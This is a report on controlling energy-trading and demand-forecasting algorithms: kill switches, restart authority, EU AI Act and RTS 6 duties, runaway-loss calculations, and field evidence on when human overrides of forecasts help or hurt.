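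Suppose the supplier's algorithm may buy up to 100 MWh an hour, which costs €8,000 at €80 per MWh. If someone restarts it at six in the evening and nobody checks it until six the next morning, it could spend €96,000, so the person who approves the restart should have authority to spend that much. If a colleague will check it every hour, authority to spend €8,000 is enough.

The CFA Institute article recommends that no single team should be able to "quietly increase autonomy", and this applies equally to a retailer. The buyers who find the software's interruptions tiresome should not also decide how often it must stop for approval. Many companies have more basic work to do first, since EY found that only 65% of organisations could halt an AI agent immediately or revoke its access.

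### Why the AI Act's stop button rarely applies to trading

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 14 does not cover who may restart the system.

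These duties apply only to high-risk systems and are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A trading loss does not usually threaten any of these, and the Act does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

The supplier has to look more closely, because the list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which draws on its draft guidelines, gives examples that fit the supplier's software. According to the page, a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk when other systems handle safety. Nor is a human-supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though a malfunction could mislead market participants and affect grid stability. The Commission's reason is that the system has no direct link to the potential harm.

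The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes a further condition in the draft, that the authorities must have designated the company using the system as a "critical entity". A small supplier may well not have that designation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, supports the same conclusion. Under it, software that serves only non-safety purposes, such as automation or performance optimisation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Someone could argue that a very large supplier's purchasing errors might contribute to a blackout, but the Commission would probably reject that argument, judging by its imbalance example. The Commission consulted on the guidelines in draft until 23 June 2026, so the supplier should check the final version.

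The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Even if the supplier's software counted as high-risk, it would not need an Article 14 stop button before December 2027. If it was already in use by then, it would need one only after a significant change to its design.

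### Many people to stop, few to restart

The case for letting many people stop the software is that a needless stop usually costs little, while missing a necessary one can cost a great deal. There is little public evidence on how often stops are needless, because firms have little reason to publish those cases and regulators mostly investigate algorithms that ran for too long. A calculation with invented numbers can still show what the argument depends on.

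A needless stop costs the supplier €300 if its trader has to buy the last 30 MWh by hand at €10 per MWh more than the algorithm would have paid. If the algorithm has received the false forecast of 5,000 MWh and nothing else limits it, it buys 4,500 MWh too much, and the supplier loses €45,000 by reselling the surplus at €10 per MWh less than it paid. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 300 in 45,000, or 1 in 150. But if a purchase limit has already capped the surplus at 140 MWh, the loss is only €1,400, and the chance has to be above about 1 in 5.

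The number of people who may stop the software matters too. Suppose the supplier has one such runaway a year, and each of these people has an independent 50% chance of catching it in time and makes one needless stop a year.

| People who may stop | Chance that someone catches the runaway | Expected yearly loss from runaways | Yearly cost of needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | €22,500 | €300 | €22,800 |
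| 3 | 87.5% | €5,625 | €900 | €6,525 |
| 6 | 98.4% | €703 | €1,800 | €2,503 |
| 12 | 99.98% | €11 | €3,600 | €3,611 |

The total cost is lowest, at about €2,450, when seven people may stop the software. If the limit on purchases caps the loss at €1,400, two people are enough. Letting many people stop the software is therefore good advice for a firm with weak limits, but a trader and a risk officer can be enough if the limits are tight.

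The assumption that people notice faults independently is optimistic, because people who watch the same screen tend to miss the same faults. A third trader therefore adds less protection than an engineer who reads the server logs. This favours spreading the power to stop the software across departments over simply giving it to more people.

Restricting restarts makes needless stops more expensive, because the software stays off until someone with authority approves a restart. If the supplier could not reach that person for several hours and each needless stop cost €3,000 instead of €300, the best number of people with permission to stop the software in the €45,000 case would fall from seven to three. A firm that wants many people to have that permission therefore needs to keep someone who can approve a restart on call whenever the software runs.

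Firms still have good reasons to let only a few people restart the software. The people most eager to restart it are often those whose results suffer while it is off, and they may settle for the first plausible explanation of the fault. A second person can ask whether anyone has found the cause.

The table below is the author's example of how the supplier might divide these powers. No rule prescribes this division. Pausing means stopping the algorithm from sending new orders, and revoking access means withdrawing the credentials the software uses to reach the market.

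| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Trader, risk officer, compliance officer or engineer on duty; operations director | None, but they must tell the others at once and record the reason |
| Cancel waiting orders | Trader, risk officer or compliance officer on duty; operations director | The engineer may do it if neither the trader nor the risk officer answers within a minute |
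| Flatten | Trader on duty | The risk officer must agree to any sale or purchase above 100 MWh |
| Revoke access | Engineer or risk officer on duty | They cancel waiting orders first if they can |
| Restart after a false alarm | Risk officer on duty, at the trader's request | The software is unchanged and someone has explained the alarm |
| Restart after a fault or a repair | Operations director and risk officer together | The engineer has shown that the repair works in a test |

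The engineer may pause the software on his own judgement because he might see an error message before any trade goes wrong, and a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. He may not flatten, because that means trading at whatever price the market offers, and he cannot judge whether that price is reasonable. The compliance officer has no part in ordinary restarts, but if she stopped the software because she suspected manipulation, the supplier should also require her agreement before the software trades again.

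The arrangement needs at least two people on duty, because the trader who restarts the algorithm cannot also be the risk officer who approves the restart. A supplier too small to staff this at night could run the algorithm overnight under a much lower purchase limit and, if it is stopped, leave it off until morning.

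## What happens in the minutes after someone stops it?

"Stopping" trading software can mean any of five actions, and each leaves something undone.

| Action | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new orders | The algorithm sends nothing more | Orders already at the exchange can still trade, and the position remains |
| Cancel open orders | Removes orders that have not yet traded | The position remains, and a running algorithm may send replacements |
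| Flatten the position | Sells the surplus or buys back the shortfall | The fault remains, and a running algorithm may rebuild the position |
| Revoke access | Cuts the program's connection or withdraws its credentials | Waiting orders may stay at the exchange, and the position remains |
| Switch to a fallback | A simpler method or a person takes over | The position remains, and other programs may still use the faulty output |

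Pausing the algorithm before cancelling its waiting orders prevents it from replacing them. If the invented supplier's trader cancels six waiting orders while the algorithm is running, the algorithm may calculate that the supplier still needs 60 MWh and send six new ones.

### What a runaway buys before anyone reacts

Suppose a fault makes the supplier's algorithm buy 1 MWh at €80 ten times a second, and sellers keep offering power at that price. An alert appears after five seconds, and the trader stops the algorithm two minutes later. These figures are invented, and such heavy buying would normally push the price up.

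| Time since the fault began | Event | Bought so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Alert appears | 50 MWh | €4,000 |
| 10 seconds | A throttle set at 100 repeats would halt the algorithm | 100 MWh | €8,000 |
| 2 minutes 5 seconds | Trader stops the algorithm | 1,250 MWh | €100,000 |

Article 16 of RTS 6 allows investment firms no more than those five seconds for the alert, but it sets no deadline for the human response, which must follow "as soon as possible". The response time matters far more in this example, where an alert after one second instead of five would save 40 MWh and a response after one minute instead of two would save 600 MWh. Two minutes is fairly quick, since Citigroup's trader needed about three.

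For the supplier's everyday purchases, Better Regulation's text of REMIT's Article 5a requires proper monitoring but sets no time limit in seconds. The supplier could therefore choose a slower alert, but at ten purchases a second, each extra second of delay would cost it €800.

### What the kill switch must do

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, an investment firm's kill switch must be able to cancel orders at every exchange the firm is connected to, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. A trader needs that information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without also cancelling everyone else's.

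ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that firms do not have to connect all their systems so that one button can cancel everything. A kill switch may combine several switches with written procedures, but a single decision must be enough to immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. If the supplier traded derivatives through two separate systems, the trader could cancel orders in one and have a colleague cancel those in the other. The colleague should not need a manager's approval first, because that would be a second decision.

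Article 12 covers cancelling orders, which would do little against the runaway above because its orders trade almost at once, leaving hardly anything to cancel. The algorithm keeps buying and the loss keeps growing until someone pauses it. Article 14 addresses this by requiring arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the trading system where appropriate.

Commercial tools differ in what they cancel and how quickly. *Emergency Controls*, from the trading-software company CQG, describes a screen the company built in response to the EU requirement. The user can select orders to cancel by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the request to buy or sell orders. The user has to confirm the request, and the cancellation may then take several seconds and cannot be undone. Afterward, the screen shows how many orders it cancelled and any errors. Someone has to read this report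 because an order that was not cancelled can still trade.

Exchanges offer kill switches of their own. *Kill Switch*, from the US exchange operator CME Group, describes one that blocks new orders in less than a second, though cancelling existing orders can take longer. This switch does not cancel orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, and it leaves one type of bulk quote in place. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes a switch on a US futures exchange that rejects new orders but cancels open ones only if the user selects that option. The block lasts until the exchange's staff reset it or the system restarts for the next trading segment. A faulty program that is still connected could then start trading again.

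*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, treats a kill switch as a last resort and argues that it may even be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. The runaway example partly supports this, because the throttle would have stopped the algorithm almost two minutes before the trader did. But Citigroup had many automatic controls in 2022, and its trader still had to cancel the remaining orders by hand. Few firms can be confident enough in their automatic controls to do without the switch.

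### Why cancelling can leave a hedge half built

Cancelling an order can be unsafe even though the firm buys and sells nothing. Some orders exist to reduce a risk that the firm already has, and cancelling those leaves the risk in place.

Suppose the supplier has promised a factory 100 MWh at a fixed price of €85 per MWh. Until it buys that power, it loses money if the market price rises above €85, so its algorithm places ten purchase orders of 10 MWh each. This is a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another commitment. Four orders have traded when the trader spots an unrelated fault and cancels all open orders. The supplier still has to buy 60 MWh. If the price rises from €80 to €100 before it does, the power costs €1,200 more than planned.

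The trader could have avoided this by cancelling only the faulty algorithm's orders, if the supplier records which algorithm sent each one. If she uses a switch that cancels everything, she needs another way to trade. FIA notes that some kill switches let through orders that reduce risk, but CME's switch blocks every message except those that keep the connection alive. To complete a hedge, a customer would need another broker, another exchange or a separate account that the block does not cover. A firm should check this beforehand, because the kill switch is hardest to work around when a position is still exposed.

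### Why flattening fast can cost more than waiting

After the runaway, the supplier owns 1,250 MWh for that evening and needs only 60 MWh. Its trader could sell the other 1,190 MWh at once, but the highest bids usually cover only small volumes. Suppose buyers will take 200 MWh at €78 per MWh, another 400 MWh at €70 and the remaining 590 MWh at €55. The supplier would receive €76,050 for power that cost €95,200, a loss of €19,150.

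If she sells in small pieces over the next three hours, she might get an average of €75 as new buyers arrive, losing €5,950. The market price may fall in the meantime, but with these numbers waiting loses less unless the price falls by more than about €11 per MWh on average while she sells. She also cannot wait indefinitely, because trading for that evening's power closes before delivery and any surplus is then settled at a price she does not choose. With the throttle, the surplus would have been only 40 MWh, which she could have sold to the first buyer for a loss of €80.

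The thin market in this example is realistic. The Dutch energy regulator, ACM, reports in *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024) that some traders it interviewed found only small volumes at the best prices. Several said that short-term power trades were once typically around 100 MWh but could now be as small as 0.01 MWh. Larger trades had become harder to make without moving the price, particularly by hand, because algorithms often place a slightly better offer within milliseconds.

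Letting a person take over works less well as an emergency plan when there is a lot of energy to sell. A trader can easily sell 40 MWh by hand but may struggle with 1,190 MWh. The supplier could keep a second, simpler program that only splits a large sale into small orders. It should not use the same data feed or order code as the main algorithm, or one fault could disable both.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions by other means, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. RTS 6 does not require the firm to close its positions after a stop. Rushing to sell a large surplus in a thin market could create such conditions, so the plan should include a rule for how fast to sell, such as a maximum share of the trading volume in each quarter of an hour, so that the trader does not have to invent one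 under pressure.

### When the connection drops

A program can also lose contact with the exchange without anyone stopping it. Its orders may then keep trading while the firm cannot see or cancel them. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a participant's orders when the connection fails.

CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains how the exchange detects a failure. The firm's system and the exchange regularly send each other short "heartbeat" messages. If the exchange receives nothing for longer than the agreed interval, it sends a test message. If it gets no reply by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second interval, this would take about a minute. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes a similar system that cancels after two silent intervals of at least five seconds each, so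 the firm's orders stay exposed for at least ten seconds.

At CME, the mechanism leaves some orders in place:

- It does not cancel orders that remain valid beyond the current day.
- It does nothing if a backup connection takes over, or if the firm logs out in the normal way. A trader who logs out properly to make the system safe may therefore leave her orders in the market.
- It cannot cancel orders during periods when the exchange allows no cancellations.

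Firms also cannot assume that the protection is on. CME enables it for new connections, while Deribit's *Cancel On Disconnect* states that it is never on by default. A table by the software company Trading Technologies lists it as compulsory at the exchange group ICE. FIA wants the choice left to the participant, because cancelling can add risk. In the factory hedge, for example, a brief network failure would cancel the remaining purchases just as a kill switch would.

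Cancel-on-disconnect also does not help against a runaway program, which stays connected, unless someone revokes its access. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that when the exchange closes a firm's connection to stop harmful trading, the firm's orders stay active unless cancel-on-disconnect is enabled. The firm can still cancel them with the kill switch or a separate order-management tool, or a registered contact can phone the exchange. An engineer at the supplier should therefore have the exchange's phone number on paper, since a network failure may also cut off the tools that normally show it.

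One participant in ACM's survey had a similar safeguard against absent staff. Its algorithm stopped trading after too long without manual input. This could keep an unattended algorithm from trading all night, but it would not have caught the two-minute runaway.

### Stopping a forecast

Forecasting software has no open orders to cancel when it is stopped, but the programs and people that use its forecasts still need a number, and they may keep using the last one if they don't get a replacement. The supplier therefore has to choose a fallback forecast, decide how old a forecast can be and still be used, and tell everyone who uses the forecasts.

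The simplest fallback is the last forecast made before the fault. Two others are actual demand in the same hour a week earlier, adjusted for temperature and holidays, and a forecast bought from an outside company. Each should be ready in advance and share as few inputs as possible with the main forecast. If none is available, a blank field or a clear warning is safer than a placeholder such as the minus one in Citigroup's system.

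How long the last forecast stays useful depends on how quickly it loses accuracy. Suppose the supplier's forecast misses actual demand by an average of 10 MWh when it is new and by 3 MWh more for every hour of age, while the demand figure from a week earlier misses by 25 MWh. After five hours the two are equally accurate, so the supplier should then switch to last week's figure. A sudden cold spell could make the old forecast useless much sooner. The supplier should measure the forecast's age from its latest data, not from when the program last published it, because a program whose weather feed has failed could publish the same forecast every hour with a new timestamp.

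Australia's electricity market uses a fallback routinely. The market operator, AEMO, forecasts the output of wind and solar farms, but a farm may use its own forecast if AEMO has accepted it. According to WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, AEMO checks the farms' forecasts every week and switches to its own forecast wherever a farm's does worse. It uses the farm's forecast again once that forecast passes the check. If there is too little data to judge, nothing changes, so a forecast that AEMO has stopped using stays out of use. The supplier could apply the same rules to its own forecasting software.

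WattClarity reports that AEMO also encourages farms to withdraw forecasts they find inaccurate. A farm may notice a broken sensor days before the weekly check. When AEMO introduced an improved forecast of its own in November 2022, it paused new suppressions for about three months. A firm that changes its fallback should likewise recheck whether the main forecast is still better.

The owner of the forecast should tell its users when the fallback starts and ends. At the supplier, these users include the traders, the staff who plan payments and the trading algorithm. An email will not reach the algorithm, and staff may miss it, as Knight's did. It is better to attach a status to each forecast that gives the time of its data, the method used and an expiry time, so that the algorithm can block trades based on an expired forecast. FIA recommends a similar check for market prices, which blocks orders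 while someone investigates data that looks stale.

Switching to a fallback forecast can itself trigger trades. Suppose a supplier has bought 500 MWh to match its main forecast, and the fallback forecast is 470 MWh. The algorithm may sell 30 MWh, then buy them back when the main forecast returns. If each trade costs €2 per MWh, the supplier loses €120 although its customers' demand never changed. It can prevent this by pausing the algorithm during the switch, or by setting it to ignore differences smaller than the fallback's usual error.

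### Rehearsing a stop

RTS 6 requires firms to test their emergency arrangements every year, including the plan for open positions and the kill-switch policy. Article 10 also requires a yearly stress test of the kill switch, monitoring and other controls. This test must include a run at twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months, and it must not affect live trading.

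A request to cancel an order is also a message, so a kill switch that works when trading is quiet may be too slow when runaway software has filled the queue with orders. FIA therefore recommends that limits on message rates never block a cancellation.

The supplier could usefully rehearse by running a copy of the algorithm in a test system and introducing a fault without telling the staff on duty. It would time how long they took to notice the alert, pause the algorithm, cancel its orders and confirm with the exchange's records that none remained. It should repeat the exercise with the usual trader absent and with the main connection cut. The staff should also decide, on paper, how they would sell the surplus.

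There is little public evidence on how well firms handle the minutes after a stop. In ACM's survey, 14 of 15 firms that used or were developing algorithms had a kill switch, but ACM did not check whether the switches worked. The firms it interviewed had no fixed list of situations in which a trader must intervene, and relied on trained traders' judgement. This allows for unexpected faults, but leaves traders to decide under pressure whether a strange pattern is serious enough to intervene. Rehearsals give them some practice, and a few fixed triggers, such as buying more than twice the expected volume, would make the decision automatic in the clearest cases.

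A firm should repeat the rehearsal when it changes the kill switch. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes to kill-switch logic.

### What to check before restarting

The firm first needs to know what it owns. Its own records may be wrong after a fault, so it should compare them with those of the exchange and its broker. RTS 6 requires investment firms to do this in real time when the exchange or broker provides the information in real time. Many exchanges supply a "drop copy", a report of a participant's trades that does not pass through the participant's trading program. The firm should also look for orders that are still open, including any valid for several days.

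Once a test shows that the repair works, the firm must confirm that the corrected version is on every server, which Knight did not do. The data feeds must be current, and any limit that staff loosened during the incident must be back at its normal setting.

The algorithm also has to account for what happened while it was off. Suppose it had bought 20 of the required 60 MWh when a trader stopped it and bought the other 40 MWh by hand. If nobody enters her purchases before the restart, the algorithm will buy another 40 MWh.

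Even after these checks, the supplier should restart with a low limit. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, the FCA praised firms that sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely before expanding. The practice concerned new deployments, but it suits a repaired algorithm equally well. The supplier could allow purchases of 5 MWh at first, compare each one with the exchange's report, and restore the normal limit after an hour without errors.

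## Do people improve the results when they override single decisions?

People sometimes improve the results. In field studies, they improved automated forecasts and inventory decisions when they had information the software lacked, such as the prospects of a new product. Many of their changes had no such basis, and these often made the results worse. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers and retailers, whose records let researchers compare the software's number with the person's.

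### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In each company, a program forecast demand for individual products and planners could then change the forecast. The researchers compared both versions with actual demand. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggested a general bias towards optimism.

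*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Planners at the three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer that forecast weekly, changed 8% of the forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the average error of the forecasts that planners changed, as a percentage of actual demand.

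| Direction of change | Manufacturers: software | Manufacturers: planners | Retailer: software | Retailer: planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers' upward changes were usually better than the averages suggest. The median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% after these changes, so a few very large mistakes caused most of the harm. At the retailer, the median error doubled after upward changes, and about half of those changes went in the wrong direction. Staff there had often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the demand they expected, so some of the apparent errors were stock decisions entered in the wrong field.

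The retailer's software was also less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's demand, so planners were partly making up for poor forecasts. Better software would leave them less to correct.

In the 2006 version, Fildes and colleagues found that cancelling the smaller half of all changes brought little or no gain, even though small changes often do damage. Most small downward changes went in the right direction, and the worst damage came from large upward ones. Halving the upward changes worked better, cutting the average error in data set aside for testing from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. Halving the downward changes raised the average error. Under a rule that halves only upward changes, if a planner at the invented supplier raised a forecast from 500 to 540 MWh, the company would use 520, but if she cut it to 480, the company would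 use 480.

A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), was less favourable to planners. It applied one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically reduced error and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were the most useful. It found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to react to cues that had little or nothing to do with future demand.

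### Field experiments that measured profit

Planners choose which forecasts to change, so those forecasts may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which overrides take effect. It can also measure profit, which matters more to a company than accuracy.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a program's recommendations to remove certain parts from certain stores. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the program in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining parts. A likely reason is that the program has little sales history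 for a new part, while a merchant may know which cars use it.

A second experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could adjust the forecasts than when the system ran without their adjustments. The merchants changed a forecast, and an algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold, whereas in the 2020 experiment they replaced the final decision. This may explain the opposite results, although the products and the merchants' knowledge may also have differed. If so, the supplier's trader should enter what she knows about the closed bakery as a lower forecast and let the algorithm recalculate the orders, instead of changing them herself.

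Nearly all the net gain from overrides came from the most profitable products. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ranks the experiment's 17,476 products by the gross margin they had earned in the previous year. The top tenth produced 66% of the net gain from the 24 merchants' changes, and the top fifth produced 97%. On some less profitable products, the changes reduced profits. Among established products, merchants changed 79% of low-margin forecasts and 82% of high-margin ones, so much of their effort went to products where it added little or no profit.

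The two experiments had consistent results for growing products. In the 2025 experiment, merchants cut the average squared error of forecasts for growing products by about 60%, but made almost no difference to the error for established products.

The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether a program can tell good overrides from bad ones. Its algorithm sets discounts by default, and category managers may replace them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, Zalando took 32,000 products for which the managers' proposed prices looked worse than the algorithm's on a measure of predicted profit margin, and blocked a random subset of the managers' changes. Blocking them increased profits.

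The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every human change reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Changes that the measure rated highly increased profits, so a firm can gain by allowing only those. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, so they had good data but also some interest in presenting its pricing system favourably.

The managers at Zalando followed fashion closely and could spot a trend before it showed up in sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. A manager could therefore be right that a boot was going out of fashion and still lose money by discounting it in countries where it was selling well.

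### What this implies for trading models

Zalando's case is the closest of these to a trading desk, because its algorithm acts unless someone intervenes. None of the experiments measured traders overriding a trading model, so they give only indirect evidence about whether such overrides improve results.

Traders may do worse than merchants on some decisions. The supplier's trader may be the only person in the market who knows that the bakery has closed, so her lower demand forecast contains new information. But if she overrides a price forecast because a cold spell is coming, other traders have probably seen the same weather report, and the market price may already reflect it. She therefore has a better reason to override a demand forecast than a price forecast, unless she knows something about the price that other traders don't.

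Overrides are also harder to evaluate in trading, because a bad decision can make money by luck, whereas a merchant's mistake shows up as unsold stock. A trading desk would need many overrides before it could tell whether a trader's judgement was improving results.

### Why people override software that outperforms them

One reason people override software is algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In the first, 361 participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some saw only a statistical model's results on 15 students, some only their own, and others both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

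The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' results, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

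Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people react to mistakes. In every study that tested it, participants became less confident in the model after seeing it err. Only one study found the same drop in confidence after participants saw a person make larger errors. At the supplier, a trader who remembers the evening the software missed by 60 MWh may have forgotten the evenings when she would have missed by more.

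Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to the widespread use of algorithmic advice in everyday services such as search engines and travel sites. This is partly compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which most people without experience of the model chose it. But most users inside firms have seen the software fail.

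A small right to change the forecast can reduce the aversion. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and the researchers told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles. A second study with 816 participants varied the permitted adjustment:

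| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. When they could adjust a forecast by up to two percentiles, they adjusted it by an average of only 1.33.

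The subjects were students and paid online participants with a few dollars at stake, and they had no information that the model lacked. A trader with a career at stake may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a firm can let people make small changes of little value. If the supplier lets its trader move a 500 MWh forecast by up to 10 MWh, a bad change costs little, and she may be less inclined to ignore the software altogether.

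Applying the same small limit to every change would be harmful. It would block the large downward changes that helped most in the field studies, and a trader who knew that a factory had shut down could not cut the forecast by 60 MWh. A firm can avoid this by letting people make small changes freely and asking for a specific reason for large ones.

### When an override has a case

An override can be reasonable when the person knows a relevant fact that is missing from the software's data and can roughly judge its effect. Examples include the closed bakery, a new product with a short sales history, and a visibly broken sensor, although the firm should also repair the sensor. Before overriding, the trader can ask herself what she knows that is not in the data. If she cannot name anything, she should probably leave the forecast alone.

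Several common motives for overriding fail this test. Optimism leads sales staff to expect too much from a promotion. Incentives can also push forecasts too high even when nobody misjudges demand, for example if a manager earns a bonus for never running out of stock. In an older survey that Fildes and colleagues cite in the 2006 paper, 92% of forecasters at a multinational company thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. At Zillow, according to the investors suing it, managers raised the algorithm's prices because they wanted to buy more homes.

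People also react to chance patterns. Fildes and Goodwin mention in a conference abstract that planners may adjust a forecast because the previous one missed badly. One large miss can be bad luck, and changing the next forecast in response may add a second error. Feedback does not always help. In a laboratory experiment described in the 2006 paper, participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their adjustments reduced accuracy and cost them money.

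At the three manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments made in the month after a wrong one also went in the wrong direction. Planners sometimes defend a wrong override by saying that the promotion they expected came a month late, but if this were usually true, the next adjustment would normally be right.

Even someone with useful knowledge adds noise, because nobody can judge its effect exactly. Kesavan and colleagues set out when the knowledge outweighs the noise. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the person's change to the forecast. The new error is ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors spread, is:

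var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The person's changes also add variation, so they reduce the spread only if they correct the software's errors by enough to offset it, which requires a covariance below −½ var(η).

A trader may have to pick the right direction well over half the time to improve on the software's forecasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the supplier's software always misses by 10 MWh, equally often in each direction, and the trader always changes the forecast by 10 MWh. Her error is zero when she picks the right direction and 20 MWh when she picks the wrong one. The software's squared error is 100, and hers is either 0 or 400, so she must be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. If she changes the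 forecast by only 5 MWh, she must be right more than 62.5% of the time.

Squared error suits a firm that loses more from one large miss than from several small ones, as electricity suppliers often do. If every MWh of error costs the same, the person changing the forecast needs to choose the right direction only half the time. The manufacturers' planners did so for about two-thirds of their upward changes and 72% of their downward ones. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and their knowledge removed 4,130, so they easily met the condition.

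### Measuring the effect with forecast value added

Forecast value added measures how much each step of the forecasting process improves accuracy, so companies can use it to check whether their own people help. In a critical review, Doherty (2024) says its aim is to eliminate waste by evaluating what each department contributes to a forecast. The calculation starts from a forecast that takes almost no work to make, usually a repeat of the last known figure.

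The invented supplier forecasts daily demand for a small group of business customers. Demand was 105 MWh on the day before the example begins. The last column shows how much closer the planner's forecast came to actual demand than the software's did.

| Day | Actual demand (MWh) | Previous day's demand | Software | Planner | Planner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 104 | 108 | −4 |
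| 2 | 110 | 100 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 110 | 95 | 93 | +2 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 | 112 | 118 | +6 |
| **Average miss** | | 16.25 | 5.25 | 4.25 | **+1** |

The software's value added is 11 MWh a day, since it cuts the average miss from 16.25 MWh to 5.25 MWh. The planner adds another 1 MWh. If each MWh of error costs the supplier €10, her work saves €10 a day, which only just covers her time if she spends 15 minutes on it at €40 an hour. Review meetings can cost far more. Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a pharmaceutical company that held 17 of them a month, taking up about 80 person-hours.

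Four days are also too few to show that the planner helps. Without the fourth day, she would have made the forecasts slightly worse. If her results kept varying as much as they did here, the supplier would need about 70 days before an average gain of 1 MWh was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

A more accurate forecast does not always earn more money. A 2025 experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, which measured both accuracy and profit, supports this. On an evening when power is scarce, being 10 MWh short may cost the supplier €2,000, while having 10 MWh too much may cost €100. A planner who adds a little to the forecast on such evenings will look inaccurate but save money. It is better to leave the safety margin out of the demand forecast and set it separately, so that the firm can judge each one. The retailer in the 2006 study had merged the two and could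 not judge either clearly.

### An override log that changes people's rights

Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007) and found that many organisations would forecast better if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments. A firm needs a record of its overrides to set sensible limits. Three of the four companies in the 2006 study had software with a field for notes, but planners filled it in so irregularly that they could not use it to explain their past changes.

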